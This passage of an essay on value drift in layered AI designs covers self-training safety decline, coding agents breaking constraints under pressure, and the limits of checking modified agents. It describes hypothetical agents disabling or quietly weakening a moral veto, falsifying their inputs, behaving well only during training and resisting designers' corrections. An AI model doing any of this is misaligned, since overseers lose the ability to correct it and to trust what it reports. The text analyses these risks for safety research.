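Byrnes finds both options in each dilemma unacceptable. He tentatively prefers continued updating to locking values in, mainly because people already live this way. People would face both dilemmas with their own values even if nobody could build such an AI. He also thinks an AI could use foresight to preserve the values it cares about. Using the AI as an adviser would postpone some of the shifts, because it could start work before new technology transformed the world. But Byrnes concedes that thinking hard about philosophy could change the AI's concepts even without new technology.

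The human precedent is weaker than it looks because people revise their values slowly, among others who have similar instincts and enough power to object. A single powerful AI might change as much in months, with no equals to object. However, the pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue observes that people tend to go wrong when they lose social contact or gain unchecked power. If that is because they need regular feedback, it is a reason to keep updating.

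A more serious problem with the appeal to foresight is that an agent can protect good values only if it already has them and can predict what would change them. The same ability would let it avoid corrections from people. If it preserved everything important to it, that would be another kind of lock-in, in which the agent decides what to lock. Updating still seems better as long as people can inspect and reverse each change, because frozen labels can lose their meaning without anyone noticing. Explicit modules such as GRACE make changes easier to inspect and reverse because people can read every new rule and priority.

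### Evidence from models that keep changing

Recent experiments show that values can shift without anyone intending it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured the safety of language models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. Safety declined in every model, gradually over successive steps of self-training. A moral module stored outside the network would not decay in this way, but it would have to screen plans from a less safe planner. If self-training doubled the share of harmful plans and the module still caught the same proportion of them, twice as many would get through.

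An agent can also drift within a single task, without any further training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents written constraints and then pressured them with appeals to a competing value, such as security when the constraint favoured convenience. The agents broke their constraints more often as the task went on, especially when the pressure appealed to a safety-related value. Haiku 4.5 followed its constraints strictly when there was no pressure but was still vulnerable to pressure, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may resist better. This matters for any module that communicates with the planner through text, because values already in the planner's network can override the module's instructions, and an attacker can appeal to those values.

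Developers can at least monitor such changes. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked how much and how early in training small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models changed their stances on topics such as climate change and family relationships. Developers could run similar checks after every update to learn when to retest the coupling between the layers.

Deciding which changes to accept is harder. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) distinguishes continual alignment from the usual problem of teaching a model new facts without making it forget old ones. When people's preferences change, new feedback may contradict old feedback, and someone has to decide which values to preserve, which to update and which to apply only in certain contexts. Some training methods weight old feedback so that new feedback does not erase it. The weight controls how fast the model changes but does not measure whether the change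 is an improvement. For example, if a clinic's new advice favours contacting relatives, the date of the advice is not enough to determine whether the clinic has corrected an error or relaxed a standard.

### Gandhi's pill

An agent that can modify itself may have its own reasons to resist or pursue a change in values. Yudkowsky and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment about Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. If someone offered him a pill that he knew would make him want to kill, he would probably refuse it, because he judges the result by his current values. They argue that most goals should be stable in the same way, provided the AI can correctly predict the effects of modifying itself.

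In a layered design, the agent tends to preserve the values of its goal system. Suppose a veto makes the delivery robot take the longer route whenever somebody is drowning. A robot that values only deliveries scores 0.15 more on the direct route, so it gains by disabling the veto. It might get the same result less conspicuously, for instance by raising the threshold at which the module recognises a drowning person.

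If the robot's own objective values a rescue at more than 0.15, it would make the rescue anyway and gain nothing by disabling the veto. If the module sometimes detects swimmers that the planner would miss, the robot has a reason to protect it. A goal system that shares only some of the module's values may protect part of the module and weaken the rest. For example, an assistant that cared about patients' safety but not their privacy might keep the rule about reporting danger and delete the one about confidential data.

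The argument also applies to training signals. Training changes the goal system itself, so an agent that foresees the change may try to avoid it, perhaps by behaving well only while its behaviour affects its training. An agent can do any of this only if it understands that it can be changed and has some means of influencing the process. A simple delivery robot that lacks both would leave its module alone.

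### When an agent preserves its goals

An early formal version of the argument appeared in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which proved that a certain kind of agent would not choose to modify its own utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for it. That agent modified itself only if it expected a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, removed this restriction and showed that the result depends on how the agent evaluates its future. They compared three kinds of agent:

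| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Predicts how a self-change will alter its later actions? | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Not necessarily | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its current goals | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current goals | Yes | Avoids harmful changes |

Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface: typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score of 1. A hedonistic agent types the command because every future position will then get the maximum score. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive and keep receiving that score. An ignorant agent has no reason to type the command or avoid it, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent predicts that its altered self would stop trying to win, which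 is a bad result by its current goals.

A realistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues define it, anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. They prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by the original goals in the situations it actually reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

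The theorem protects only the goal system's utility function. To the planner, a separate moral module is part of the world, and a realistic agent will treat it as an asset or an obstacle. The theorem also does not stop an agent from falsifying its inputs. The chess program might leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard software to report wins. If the planner receives a moral score as a number from another component, it might interfere with that number in the same way. The theorem also excludes ordinary learning, because its model does not count an algorithm that adjusts its choices with experience as self-modifying. It therefore gives no protection against the gradual losses found in *Your Agent May Misevolve*.

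Even where the theorem applies, stable goals can cause problems. If the designers got the original goals wrong and want to change them, a realistic agent will resist. If it is supposed to learn its values over time, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns, because future lessons would change what it pursues. This is a problem when the moral module depends on human advice. An agent whose goal system values the module's current judgments has a reason to block later corrections. If the goal system instead values whatever the module will judge in future, the agent has a reason to make the module approve of everything. Designers want an agent that accepts its advisers' corrections but makes none of its own, which is why Nayebi's utility heads give deference the largest weight.

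A reader of Byrnes's post suggests a compromise in which the agent forecasts where a series of changes to its values would lead. It could then reject a series that ended in torture because torture is bad by its current values. The designer would also add some motivation to defer to human feedback, so that the agent doesn't defend arbitrary starting values in the same way. This is sensible, but it needs decent starting values and a balance between preserving them and deferring to feedback. Byrnes believes his own proposals would remain stable under self-modification if they worked at all, but says he has not thought about this carefully.

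### Small errors in choosing

Real agents do not choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the guarantee when the agent's choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss of future value could be as large as

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

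where γ is the discount factor and each step is worth between 0 and 1. The loss can grow because a distant mistake looks small from the present. A change that takes effect many steps from now can be very harmful when it arrives and still cost less than ε after discounting, so the agent may accept it.

With γ = 0.99, the most the agent can expect to gain from any point onwards is 100. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss grows from 0.01 to the full 100 in about 920 steps. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, the maximum gain is 10, and the agent could lose all of it within about 70 steps. These are worst cases, in which the agent can change itself in any way at any time and nobody corrects it, and many real agents would do much better.

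The researchers found that small errors in the agent's values or beliefs do not compound like this, as long as it always makes the best choice according to those values and beliefs. Such an agent loses at most 2 out of 100 if its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step. Errors in belief, however, can cause large losses from the start. For an error of 0.01, the upper bound on the loss is already 99.5, and the worst-case loss is at least half of that. In a layered agent, a planner that starts out sharing the module's values may therefore still lose them through a long series of modifications that each looked almost harmless.

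### What nobody can verify in general

One response would be to check the agent after every modification. Nayebi would build the safety scores into the agent and make every successor inherit them, but notes that an attacker might overwrite them. Nayebi therefore asks whether a checker could decide, for any modified agent and its environment, whether the agent will ever violate its safety conditions.

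No checker can always tell whether an agent will misbehave. For any computer program P, one can build an agent that only runs P and then, if P finishes, performs a forbidden action. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave could also tell whether any program will finish, which Turing proved impossible. According to Nayebi, adding current oversight methods, such as a debate between AIs, does not remove this limit.

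The result covers arbitrary agents over unlimited time. It does not rule out proving that one carefully designed agent is safe, just as Turing's theorem does not rule out proving that a simple loop will end. Nayebi doubts that people would restrict themselves to such agents. Engineers can easily check that a moral module's file has not changed, but that does not establish whether the planner obeys the module or still represents the world in terms the module can judge.

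Checking becomes possible when it covers only a fixed number of steps, H. A checker can run the agent in a simulator for H steps, repeat this many times and estimate how often the agent breaks a condition. Nayebi shows that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the agent and the length of the test. The method can also add random noise to protect private data, and the developer need not reveal the model's weights to outsiders.

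The test in the proof is less strict than the paper's definition of safety. The definition requires a zero probability of a violation within H steps, but an agent passes the test if its estimated probability is below 1/4. An agent that broke a condition in one run out of ten would usually pass. A stricter test would take more runs. Without added noise, ruling out a violation rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs with no violations. A clean result would also apply only to situations like those in the simulator, and an agent might misbehave at step H + 1. For a module that guards against slow drift, a short test is therefore useful mainly if engineers repeat it after every change.

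### Unequal growth

The planner and the module also improve at different speeds. Developers can make a planner more capable with more data, more computing power and automatic rewards for finished tasks. A module like GRACE's improves when a person notices a mistake, works out the reason and explains it. If advisers can examine 100 decisions a day and the agent makes 10,000, they see 1% of them. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, they see 0.1%, and its decisions are probably harder to judge.

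Self-modification would make the difference much larger. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an AI that makes a million successive changes to its code and must avoid a catastrophe in all of them. If the risks are equal and independent, each change could carry a risk of only about one in 100 million for the total to stay below 1%. A person who checked one change a minute without a break would need nearly two years to check them all.

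The moral scores may not keep pace with the agent either. Nayebi reports that current signals for honesty and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, but will need richer data for agents that use tools for hours. Nobody seems to have directly measured how a fixed module performs as its planner improves. An experiment could pair the same module with increasingly capable planners on the same tasks, then count the violations it misses and the good plans it blocks.

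Letting another AI give the advice would improve the moral module faster, but people would then have to check that the adviser's own values and concepts had not drifted. A goal system that chose its own upgrades would have little reason to improve the module, since doing so would not raise its task score.

The most practical remedy is to control when the planner changes. Developers could freeze it between releases, test each new version with the moral module, and release it only after advisers have corrected any mismatches. This keeps the two components roughly matched, but the planner can change only as fast as people can review it. It also rules out the continual learning that would make an agent most useful in a changing environment.
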